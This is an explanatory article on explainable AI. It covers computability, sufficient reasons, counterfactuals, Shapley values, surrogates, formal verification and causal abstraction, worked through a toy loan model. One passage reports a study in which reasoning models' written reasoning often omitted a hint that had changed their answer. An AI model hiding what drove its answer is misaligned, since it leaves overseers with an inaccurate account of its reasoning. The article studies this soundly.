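# Computable explanations of AI systems: definitions and objections

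## What "computable" and "explanation" mean for a trained model

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to account for why trained systems produce their outputs. Most of its methods give a person something to look at, such as a heat map laid over an X-ray or a list of the factors behind a refused loan. Because an explanation can satisfy its reader and still be false, some researchers want explanations precise enough that a program can derive predictions from them, generate them, or test whether they are true of the system. "Computable explanation" is a loose name for explanations of this kind. Some critics argue that exact explanations of large AI systems cannot exist in any usable form, while others argue that they can exist but teach us nothing.

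### A trained model is a fixed function

A trained model is a function, meaning that it takes an input and returns an output. In a neural network, the dominant kind of model today, the input is a list of numbers, which the network combines layer by layer with other numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs on example data are good. After training, the weights are fixed, and together with the code that runs the network they determine the output for every possible input.

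Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight in a neural network exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter any internal value at will. Biologists have far less access to cells. Yet researchers typically cannot say how a network does what it does.

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, but there is still a fixed function to explain. The network only computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a separate step draws one at random. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) treat the random numbers as a second input, so the same prompt and random numbers give the same answer. They also prove that a program can calculate the probabilities of the possible answers from the prompt.

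### Computable, decidable, tractable

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, such as "double the number, then add one". A function, such as addition, is computable if some program calculates its value for every allowed input. In the 1930s several mathematicians, including Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, defined computability precisely in quite different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) records that all the definitions classify the same functions as computable.

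There are more functions than programs, so most functions have no program. Suzuki and Wang observe that most functions can have no individual explanation either, because an explanation, like a program, is a finite string of symbols. AI systems do not have this problem, because they run on computers and are therefore computable.

A yes/no question about a class of cases is decidable if some program answers it correctly in every case. For example, whether a number is even is decidable. Turing proved that whether a program will ever stop on a given input is undecidable, because no program can answer this correctly for every program and input.

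A problem can be decidable no matter how long it takes to solve. Computer scientists call a problem tractable when some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Deciding whether two numbers share a factor is tractable, because Euclid's algorithm needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts this with deciding whether White can force a win in chess on an *n* by *n* board. That problem is also decidable, but the known methods search through a number of cases that grows at least exponentially with the size of the board.

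The Kolmogorov complexity of an object or function is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this quantity to measure how simple an explanation is. One advantage is that switching programming languages changes it by at most a constant, which is the same for every function. But no program can calculate it in general. You can show that a function is simple by writing a short program for it, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter one exists.

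### One loan decision, three programs

Suppose that a lender's model looks at three yes/no features: whether the applicant has an income, has debt, and has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not). The model approves when this short formula is true:

income AND (no debt OR guarantor)

A second program gives the same decisions by way of an expanded formula:

(income AND no debt) OR (income AND guarantor)

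A third does no reasoning whatever. It looks the applicant up in a table.

| Income | Debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | reject |
| no | no | yes | reject |
| no | no | no | reject |
| no | yes | yes | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject |

These programs give every applicant the same decision but compute it differently. For an applicant with no income, no debt and a guarantor, the short formula first evaluates its bracket to "yes", then rejects the applicant because of the missing income. In the expanded formula, both brackets evaluate to "no". The table program computes none of these intermediate answers and returns the entry in its fifth row.

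An output explanation covers which outputs a model gives for which inputs, whatever happens inside it, so any of the three programs will do. A mechanistic explanation covers the internal steps, so it matters which program the model runs. If the lender's computer runs the expanded formula, the short formula explains its outputs perfectly but gets its mechanism wrong. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write that an interpretation built on behaviour alone "describes what the model does, not how it is done". Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they use "behavioural faithfulness" for agreement in outputs and "explanatory faithfulness" for agreement in the internal steps as well.

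The difference between the two formulas matters even to someone who only cares about decisions, once somebody wants to change the model. Suppose the lender decides that a pension may count as income, but only for applicants with a guarantor. In the expanded formula, an engineer only has to edit the second mention of income. The short formula uses one income test for both routes to approval, so the same edit would also let in pensioners without a guarantor. The engineer could not tell from a complete record of past decisions which formula the model uses.

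Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish the three programs either, because it is a property of the function, and all three compute the same one. Suzuki and Wang describe a way to distinguish them by counting the internal values as part of the output. For the applicant above, the short formula then returns "yes, reject" and the expanded one returns "no, no, reject", so they compute different functions. Theorems about explaining outputs then also apply to explanations that cover internal values. These include Suzuki and Wang's own theorem on how short a complete explanation can be.

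### A phrase without an agreed definition

"Computable explanation" has no agreed definition, mainly because people disagree about what "explanation" means. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) draws on interviews with fifteen people from industry and academia. Seven thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, regardless of its inner workings, and ten tied interpretability to those workings.

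*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses the words in almost the opposite way. In the report, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation relates the output to the user's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

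Because people use these terms differently, they can agree on how a neural network works and still disagree about whether it is explainable. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the dispute to people expecting different types of explanation. It is safer to ask whether an explanation accounts for a model's outputs or its mechanism than to ask whether the model is "explainable" or "interpretable".

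The formal definitions differ as well. Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and that people can interpret by some criterion. Suzuki and Wang define a completely faithful explanation as a string of characters from which a program fixed in advance can compute the model's output probabilities for any input, to any precision. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose, whereas the other two definitions don't mention who the explanation is for. Under this definition, a model is explainable only if the audience can understand the language and the representation is accurate and serves the purpose.

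### Run, find, check

The word "computable" has its own ambiguity, since it can make three separate demands on an explanation.

In one sense of "computable", an explanation must be executable, which means it is precise enough for a program to turn it into predictions about the model. Suzuki and Wang require this, and so do Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who want explanations detailed enough that one could imagine formalising them into code that compiles.

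We can also require that an algorithm be able to find an explanation from the model, using a stated amount of computation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) surveys algorithms that find explanations such as "income and a guarantor are enough for approval, whatever the debt". Computing one such explanation is tractable for some families of model and hard for others.

Or the demand may be that an algorithm can check whether the explanation is true of the model.

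All of this is easy with eight possible applicants, and the demands are hard to tell apart until the model is large. For example, a lender's network that takes 300 yes/no answers would allow about 2 × 10^90 different applicants.

A loan officer might correctly guess the exact rule that the network follows. This explanation is executable, because a program can instantly apply the rule to any applicant. But checking the rule against every applicant is infeasible unless the network has some structure that offers a shortcut. An algorithm that searched for the true rule would have the same problem, because it could not recognise the rule when it found it.

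Now suppose the lender attaches the same sentence to every letter: "This decision reflects your overall financial profile." An algorithm can easily find this explanation, but it cannot be run or checked because it predicts nothing.

Finally, the claim that question 17 can affect the network's decision is backed by two applicants who differ only in that answer and get different decisions. Checking the claim takes two runs of the network, but finding the pair could mean searching through 2^299 candidates. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this difference with a jigsaw puzzle, which is easy to check once finished, however long it took to assemble. The claim also doesn't let us predict the decision for anyone other than those two applicants.

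Actual methods usually meet some of the demands and fall short on others. *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (2016) describes a prototype that searches for a small program that imitates a model near one input. It samples inputs, weights them by their similarity to that input, and looks for a program that reproduces the model's outputs on them. The program must have fewer than eight nodes, where a node is roughly one feature or operation. The search produces a program that runs, but the evidence that it is true of the model covers only the sampled inputs and only the model's outputs. If "no debt" counts as one node, the short loan formula has five nodes and the expanded one has seven. Both are under the limit, and matching outputs gives no reason to choose the one that the lender's computer uses.

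*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines finding circuits with checking them. A circuit is a part of a network's computation said to be responsible for a particular behaviour. The user supplies a test of whether a circuit is faithful to the full network. One of the algorithms goes through the components repeatedly, removing any that the circuit can lose and still pass the test, until it can remove no more. The resulting circuit provably passes the test and would fail it if any single component were removed. How much this establishes depends on the test.

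### The complete description that already exists

A copy of any neural network's weights and code is an explanation that meets all three demands. It runs, because it is the model. It can be found with one copy command and checked by comparing two files. It agrees with the model in every output and every internal step.

For the loan model, such a file is one line long and is a sufficient explanation. For a large language model, it holds billions of numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss something similar, the full trace of a network's computation on one input. They call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. They also say it is typically not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

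In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) accept a full list of a network's weights and connections as part of an explanation of its output. Their example is an eighteen-layer medical network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density. The grade it gives an image can be deduced from its weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the image goes into the most probable class. This fits Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's classic account from the 1940s, which required a scientific explanation to be a deduction from laws and facts. A bigger network makes the deduction longer, but no less valid. On this view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation, and "interpretation" means turning one explanation into another that people understand better. The definition in *Explanation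 Beyond Intuition* accepts such a list only if some audience can read and use it.

Whether the file of weights is called an "explanation" matters little, since both camps accept that it is complete and that it is not enough for most purposes. The unqualified impossibility objection, that no complete and computable explanation of a neural network exists, is therefore false. The objection needs a further requirement that the file of weights fails to meet, and its strength depends on the argument for that requirement.

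Shortness is the obvious criterion for an explanation. Suzuki and Wang base their argument on the premise that an explanation anyone can interpret has to be short, because people can read and remember only so much text. Shortness does seem necessary, but it is not sufficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file is smaller than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They ask that an explanation also use the concepts that the network learned in training. Gauderis and colleagues give the extreme example of describing a component of a network as "a mathematical function", a description that is short, valid and trivial.

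## Explaining outputs: statements computed from what the model does

A true statement about one of a model's decisions can be very short, even if a complete description of the model may have to be long. Formal explainable AI, a field that applies mathematical logic to trained models, starts from this fact. Its researchers want an explanation to be a statement about the model's function from inputs to outputs, exact enough that a single counterexample would refute it.

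There is a good case for basing explanations only on the function from inputs to outputs. An applicant who asks why the lender approved a loan, or what would have changed the answer, is asking about decisions. The function determines the answer to every such question, including questions about people who never applied. Nobody has to judge whether an internal number "means" creditworthiness, and the explanation remains correct after a complete rewrite of the software as long as the decisions stay the same. The software that computes the explanation can also produce a proof, and Ignatiev (2020) points out in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* that other people can check such a proof for themselves.

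The loan model approves an applicant when income AND (no debt OR guarantor) is true. For example, it approves an applicant with an income, no debt and no guarantor.

### Sufficient reasons

Write f for the model and x for the applicant. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S.

The set of all features always meets this condition, so researchers usually add that S must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) calls a set that meets both conditions an "abductive explanation", the field's other name for it.

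For this applicant, {income, no debt} is sufficient because the formula is then true with or without a guarantor. Income alone is not sufficient, since the model rejects someone with an income, a debt and no guarantor. Having no debt is not sufficient either, since the model rejects everyone without an income. Every sufficient set contains both features, so {income, no debt} is the only minimal sufficient reason.

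Other applicants have several minimal sufficient reasons. The model rejects someone with no income, a debt and no guarantor, and both {no income} and {debt, no guarantor} are such reasons. The second is minimal even though it isn't the smallest. Most software looks for a minimal set, because finding the smallest one is usually much harder.

Researchers can get shorter explanations by weakening the guarantee. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes three ways: set the remaining features to one reference value, let them vary only slightly, or let them vary at random and require the same output with high probability. If each feature of the loan model is equally likely to be yes or no, income alone leads to approval with 75% probability, so it would count as a reason at a threshold of 70% but not at 80%.

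Even the strict version guarantees only that the decision stays the same. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that the definition does not constrain the model's confidence. Confidence in "approve" could fall from 99% to 51%, and the sufficient reason would still hold.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would alter the output. A set of features C allows such a change if

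f(x′) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x′ that differs from x only on C.

Our applicant has two minimal sets of this kind, {income} and {debt}. Either losing the income or taking on a debt would be enough to cause a rejection. Finding a guarantor would not change the decision.

These sets and the sufficient reasons determine each other. A sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every set that allows a change of decision, because otherwise the decision could change while the sufficient reason still held. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every minimal counterfactual set. Here the minimal counterfactual sets are {income} and {debt}, so a sufficient reason must contain both features, which gives {income, no debt} again.

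An ordinary counterfactual covers only one altered applicant. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends it by computing which other features must stay the same for the change to guarantee the new outcome. If the loan applicant takes on a debt and still has no guarantor, rejection is guaranteed at any income. Losing the income guarantees rejection regardless of the other features. The researchers computed explanations of this type for 3,755 predictions by neural networks with at most 1,121 adjustable numbers. This took 0.3 seconds on average, and the median explanation changed one feature.

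The opposite kind of statement, "even if these features change, the decision stands", suits cases where one particular mistake would be dangerous. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a network that reads traffic signs. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much worse than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. Their method looks for the pixels that matter most for the 60 km/h mistake and proves that small changes to those pixels cannot cause it.

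### Shapley values

Feature attribution methods give each feature a number, whereas a sufficient reason only includes or excludes it. The best known of these numbers are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a payoff fairly among the members of a team.

Count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. Let v(S) be the average output over random applicants who share the features in S with our applicant. If we reveal the applicant's features one at a time, each one moves this average up or down. The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect over all possible orders:

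φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum covers every set S that does not contain feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose that the three features are independent and that each is equally likely to be yes or no. The averages are then:

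| Features revealed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| income | 3/4 |
| no debt | 1/2 |
| no guarantor | 1/4 |
| income, no debt | 1 |
| income, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| no debt, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

There are six possible orders. For example, revealing income first raises the average from 3/8 to 3/4, so income gets 3/8 in the first two rows below.

| Order | Income | No debt | No guarantor |
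|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, guarantor | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, debt | 3/8 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| debt, income, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| debt, guarantor, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| guarantor, income, debt | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| guarantor, debt, income | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | **5/12** | **7/24** | **−1/12** |

The three values add up to 5/8, which is this applicant's output minus the average output, or 1 − 3/8.

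A guarantor would change nothing for an applicant with an income and no debt, although the −1/12 is easily misread as a reason to find one. The negative value comes from the orders in which we learn about the guarantor before we learn about the debt. The Shapley values and the sufficient reason are both exact, but the Shapley values average each feature's effect over all orders, while the sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision.

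Shapley values also depend on the assumed population. If nobody else had any debt, income would get 1/2 and the other two features would get 0, even though this applicant would still lose the loan by taking on a debt.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this gap can be as bad as possible for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus an average or reference output, as the 5/8 did. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their attributions. Shapley values have both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

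The theorem also assumes that inputs are continuous and that the class of possible models is flexible enough, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, the attributions are, in the worst case, no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a higher income would raise the score.

Suppose, for example, that a lender scores people on income alone, and that incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In one model, the score equals the income. In another, the score is 0 up to an income of 0.25, then rises linearly to 1 at an income of 0.5 and falls linearly to 0.5 at an income of 1. Both models give an applicant with an income of 0.75 a score of 0.75. Both also have an average score of 0.5, so income has a Shapley value of 0.25 in each. Yet a higher income would increase the applicant's score in the first model and lower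 it in the second. This can happen because completeness ties the attribution to the model's average over everyone, and in a flexible model, a change in scores elsewhere can offset a change near one applicant.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead for every trained network. If we knew that the lender's model was a straight line, for instance, we could rule out the second model. The theorem also doesn't cover the gradient, which correctly gives the effect of a small enough change, or sufficient reasons and counterfactuals, which aren't attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, for example by trying some higher incomes to learn whether a higher income helps.

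Another possible remedy is to attribute outputs to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original. To find one, choose a class of simple models, such as short rules or weighted sums, and take the model g in that class that minimises

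Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

over a set of inputs z. The weights w(z) set how much each input matters. A global surrogate gives all inputs similar weight, whereas a local one favours inputs close to the case at hand. LIME, a widely used method, creates altered copies of an input, weights them by closeness and fits a simple model to the outputs.

"Approve anyone with an income" is a good global surrogate for the loan model because it matches the model's decision for seven of the eight possible applicants. It is wrong only for someone with an income, a debt and no guarantor. Our applicant would fit that description after taking on a debt, and the surrogate would wrongly predict approval.

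A local surrogate would do better here. The rule "approve anyone with an income and no debt" is correct for our applicant and for everyone who differs from our applicant in one feature. It is also right in seven cases out of eight, and its one mistake is on someone with an income, a debt and a guarantor, who differs from our applicant in two features. So two surrogates can be equally accurate overall and still differ on the change that matters most to the person asking.

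Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it breaks down. A surrogate is likewise useful for answering "what if" questions only if its users know roughly where it stops being reliable, and Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers rarely work this out.

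### Proof instead of sampling

LIME tests only a sample of altered inputs, so it can't guarantee anything about the others. The same is true of Anchors, which uses sampling to look for a set of features that is almost always sufficient.

Ignatiev gives the example of a model that sorts animals into classes. The model correctly classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors produces the explanation that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. But the model classifies a toad, which also has none of these, as an amphibian. A logical solver found a set of features that is sufficient: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

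Such failures were common. Ignatiev reports a test of LIME, Anchors and SHAP (a popular way of estimating Shapley values) on five datasets. The test treated the features each method picked as a sufficient reason. On data about repeat offenders, 94% of LIME's explanations were wrong, as were 99% of Anchors' and 86% of SHAP's. On lending data, the figures were 24%, 3% and 17%.

This test is harsh because LIME and SHAP were not designed to find sufficient reasons, and because a guarantee over all possible inputs has to cover animals that don't exist, such as a feathered one that gives milk. Ignatiev replies that researchers can exclude irrelevant inputs from the calculation. The results still show that people should not read LIME and SHAP explanations as rules.

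For a neural network, the guarantee comes from a verifier, a program that proves statements about every input in some region. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the idea on a toy network with three inputs, three internal units and one output score for each of two classes. On the input (0, 1, 1), the scores are 15 and 46, so the network chooses class 2. A verifier can check whether the second and third inputs are sufficient for this choice.

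The verifier fixes the second and third inputs at 1 and lets the first be anything from 0 to 1. One internal unit multiplies the inputs by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its value must lie between 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The verifier finds ranges for the other units in the same way and combines them into ranges for the scores. Class 1 must score between 15 and 22, and class 2 between 46 and 55. The lowest possible score for class 2 is higher than the highest possible score for class 1, so these few sums show that none of the infinitely many values allowed for the first input can change the decision.

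If the ranges overlap, this method proves nothing, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. A slower, exact solver can then search for an input that changes the decision. If it proves that none exists, the set is sufficient.

To get a minimal set, the usual algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one by one, calling the verifier each time. In the loan example, it might try dropping the guarantor first. The other two features are still sufficient, so it drops the guarantor for good. Neither of those two is sufficient alone, so it keeps both and returns {income, no debt}.

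Bassan and colleagues compared this approach with Anchors on 100 images from each of three standard collections. The sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of the handwritten digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the small photographs. The verified sets were always sufficient, but computing them took minutes or hours per image, compared with about a second for Anchors.

Verified explanations can also be surprising. *VeriX* (Wu, 2024) gives one for a handwritten "2" that includes black background pixels as well as the white ones that form the digit. The network's prediction depends on those background pixels being black, since white pixels there could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. Anchors, another explanation method, picked out the relevant part of a "keep right" sign, but after the background was changed, the network read the sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

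But for images the guarantee is usually narrow. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the pixels outside the explanation vary by at most 5% for digits and 1% for traffic signs and photographs. Such a proof doesn't cover replacing the whole background. The explanations are also long. For one photo network, the average explanation contained about 550 of the 1,024 pixels, and it is hard to learn much from knowing that half of a picture was enough.

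A computer can still use such sets. For one network that recognizes digits, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong, so a long explanation is a sign that the output may be wrong.

Verifiers are improving. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, though they do not guarantee that the sets are minimal. Verification still does not scale to state-of-the-art models, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026).

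### Explanations in words

Large language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a text becomes executable only when a person or another model reads it and uses it to predict what the first model will do on new inputs, so its meaning depends partly on the reader. "We approved you because your finances are stable" might lead one reader to predict that a debt would change the decision and another to predict that it would not.

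*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test. Suppose a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. If it answers no, the explanation has failed, however sensible it sounded. The explanations tested, including some from GPT-4, often led to wrong predictions. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to more accurate predictions.

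A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that decided the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When adding the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

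The test doesn't require looking inside the model. The hint is part of the input, and removing it changes the answer, so it belongs in a counterfactual explanation. When the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, a reader would wrongly predict that the answer would stay the same without it. This shows that the reasoning is incomplete, but the steps the model wrote down may still have affected the answer. Both models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

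### Three programs, one explanation

Sufficient reasons, counterfactuals, Shapley values and surrogates depend only on a model's decisions. The short loan formula, the expanded formula and the lookup table therefore have the same sufficient reason, {income, no debt}, the same two counterfactuals and the same Shapley values of 5/12, 7/24 and −1/12.

Using a verifier doesn't change this, because the verifier reads a network's weights only to prove something about the outputs. A crude verifier might find the proof for one program and miss it for another, even though a set that is sufficient for one of the three programs is sufficient for them all.

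Defenders of the approach can reply that this is how it should be, since the applicant would get the same decision from any of the programs. Critics answer that "because you have an income and no debt" sounds like a description of how the lender's computer reached its decision, but the lookup table never combines the two features in a rule. The explanation also would not help the engineer in the pension example, who needs to know which formula to edit.

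## Explaining mechanism: reproducing the model's internal steps

The engineer who wants to count pensions as income needs to know which formula the lender's computer runs, and no explanation of the computer's decisions can identify it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to answer questions of this kind. Supporters of the field argue that knowing a model's internal steps is useful even to people who never edit the model, because it helps them predict how the model will respond to untested inputs.

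*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) illustrates this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If an apple has a label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this, and a heat map that highlights the label doesn't explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons (the network's computing units) that respond both to pictures and to written words. Anyone who knew about these neurons could expect other labels to cause misclassifications too. A tester who hadn't examined the internals might have found the weakness by trying a label, but would have had no particular reason to try one.

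### Structure that a network learns

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue from the fact that networks generalise, meaning that they do well on inputs outside their training data. The world has regularities, and training data reflect them. For example, a pendulum's positions over an hour would fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position reproduce them all. A network that does well on new inputs must have captured some of the regularities in its data, so its computation should contain structure that a shorter description can express. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to extract this structure instead of inventing a plausible story that fits the outputs.

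The argument covers only networks that generalise. A network can also memorise data with random labels, in which case it contains no rule to extract, just like the lookup table for loans.

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation must give a value for each intermediate stage of the network's computation. It is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that these values closely match the network's values at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs match.

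To compare the two standards, we can turn the loan formulas into tiny neural networks. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The operation max(0, x), which is common in real networks, replaces a negative number with 0. Network A computes

h = max(0, debt − guarantor)
score = max(0, income − h)

and network B computes

u = max(0, income − debt)
v = max(0, income + guarantor − 1)
score = u + v

Each network approves an applicant whose score is above 0, and the two networks make the same decision for all eight applicants. In network A, h is 0 exactly when "no debt OR guarantor" is true, so the short formula correctly predicts both the internal value and the decision. In network B, u and v are the two brackets of the expanded formula, and neither corresponds to "no debt OR guarantor". The short formula is therefore behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to A.

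### Four conditions and three levels

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself, and not the larger system around it, such as the software that picks the next word or runs tools.
- **Ontic.** It refers only to things that really exist. "The pen fell because the aether pushed it" fails, and so would an explanation of network A that cites a "risk score" the network never computes.
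- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the causes step by step without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" states a law about a hot metal rod, whereas "its atoms vibrate more and move further apart" describes the mechanism.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible observation would refute it.

A sufficient reason such as {income, no debt} is falsifiable, but it leaves out every step between the features and the decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the model-level condition has a drawback. People mostly use systems that combine a model with other software or other models, and explaining one network may not explain what such a system does.

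The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, such as approving people who are likely to repay. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, which is where the short and expanded formulas differ. The implementation level covers the multiplications and the chips that carry them out. Researchers already know nearly everything about a neural network at the implementation level, but explanatory faithfulness belongs to the algorithmic level.

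Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be "runnable", meaning executable. The short formula is runnable, but "the network weighs income against debt" is not, because it doesn't specify what happens when the two conflict.

### Causal abstraction

A formula can match a network's internal values without explaining its decision. Suppose network B had a unit that computed h, but the rest of the network never used the result. The short formula would then predict a real internal value that plays no part in the decision. To rule this out, researchers have to change the value and see whether the decision changes.

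Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make this test precise. It has three ingredients:

1. A high-level algorithm, written as variables that each depend on earlier ones. The short formula has three inputs, the intermediate variable "no debt OR guarantor", and the decision.
2. An alignment, which assigns a group of network units to each variable and translates their values into values of that variable. In network A, h = 0 translates to "yes" and h = 1 to "no". The alignment can ignore some units.
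3. A set of interventions. An intervention forces a variable or unit to take a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run as usual.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i on the network that the alignment can translate,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network and H is the algorithm. Run gives all the values that result from a computation, τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω(i) is the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to the intervention i on the network. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

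The usual choice is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some internal values with those from another input, the source. Here are two applicants whom both networks reject:

| | Income | Debt | Guarantor | "No debt OR guarantor" | h in A | u, v in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Source | no | no | no | yes | 0 | 0, 0 |

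Copying the source's value of "no debt OR guarantor" into the base makes the short formula evaluate "yes AND yes", so it predicts approval, even though both applicants would normally be rejected. In network A, the same intervention changes h from 1 to 0, so the score becomes max(0, 1 − 0) = 1 and the network approves, as predicted.

In network B, the intervention has no effect. Both applicants produce u = 0 and v = 0, so copying these values from one to the other leaves the rejection in place. No other alignment of the short formula with u and v would work either, because the same values would have to mean "yes" for one applicant and "no" for the other. From this one experiment, the engineer learns that network B doesn't run the short formula, which a complete record of decisions could not have shown.

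Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions in this test for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With eight possible bases and eight possible sources, there are 64 interventions on "no debt OR guarantor". Network A matches the short formula on all 64. Network B matches it on 40 if we copy both u and v, and on 44 if we copy only one. If the base and source are always the same applicant, the interventions change nothing, and the score just measures ordinary agreement in outputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that for large language models, researchers in practice aim for approximate abstraction, with a score below 100%.

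### When no single unit holds the variable

Network A is unusually tidy because one unit holds one variable. Geiger and colleagues also built a tidy network by hand for a harder task. It receives two pairs of shapes and should output yes if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two answers. With three shapes, there are 531,441 ways to replace both intermediate answers, and the network's output matched the algorithm's for all of them.

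Trained networks are usually messier. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that learned the same task from examples. Researchers could not find separate groups of units that held the two intermediate answers, but the algorithm did match the network after they rotated the space of values in a layer.

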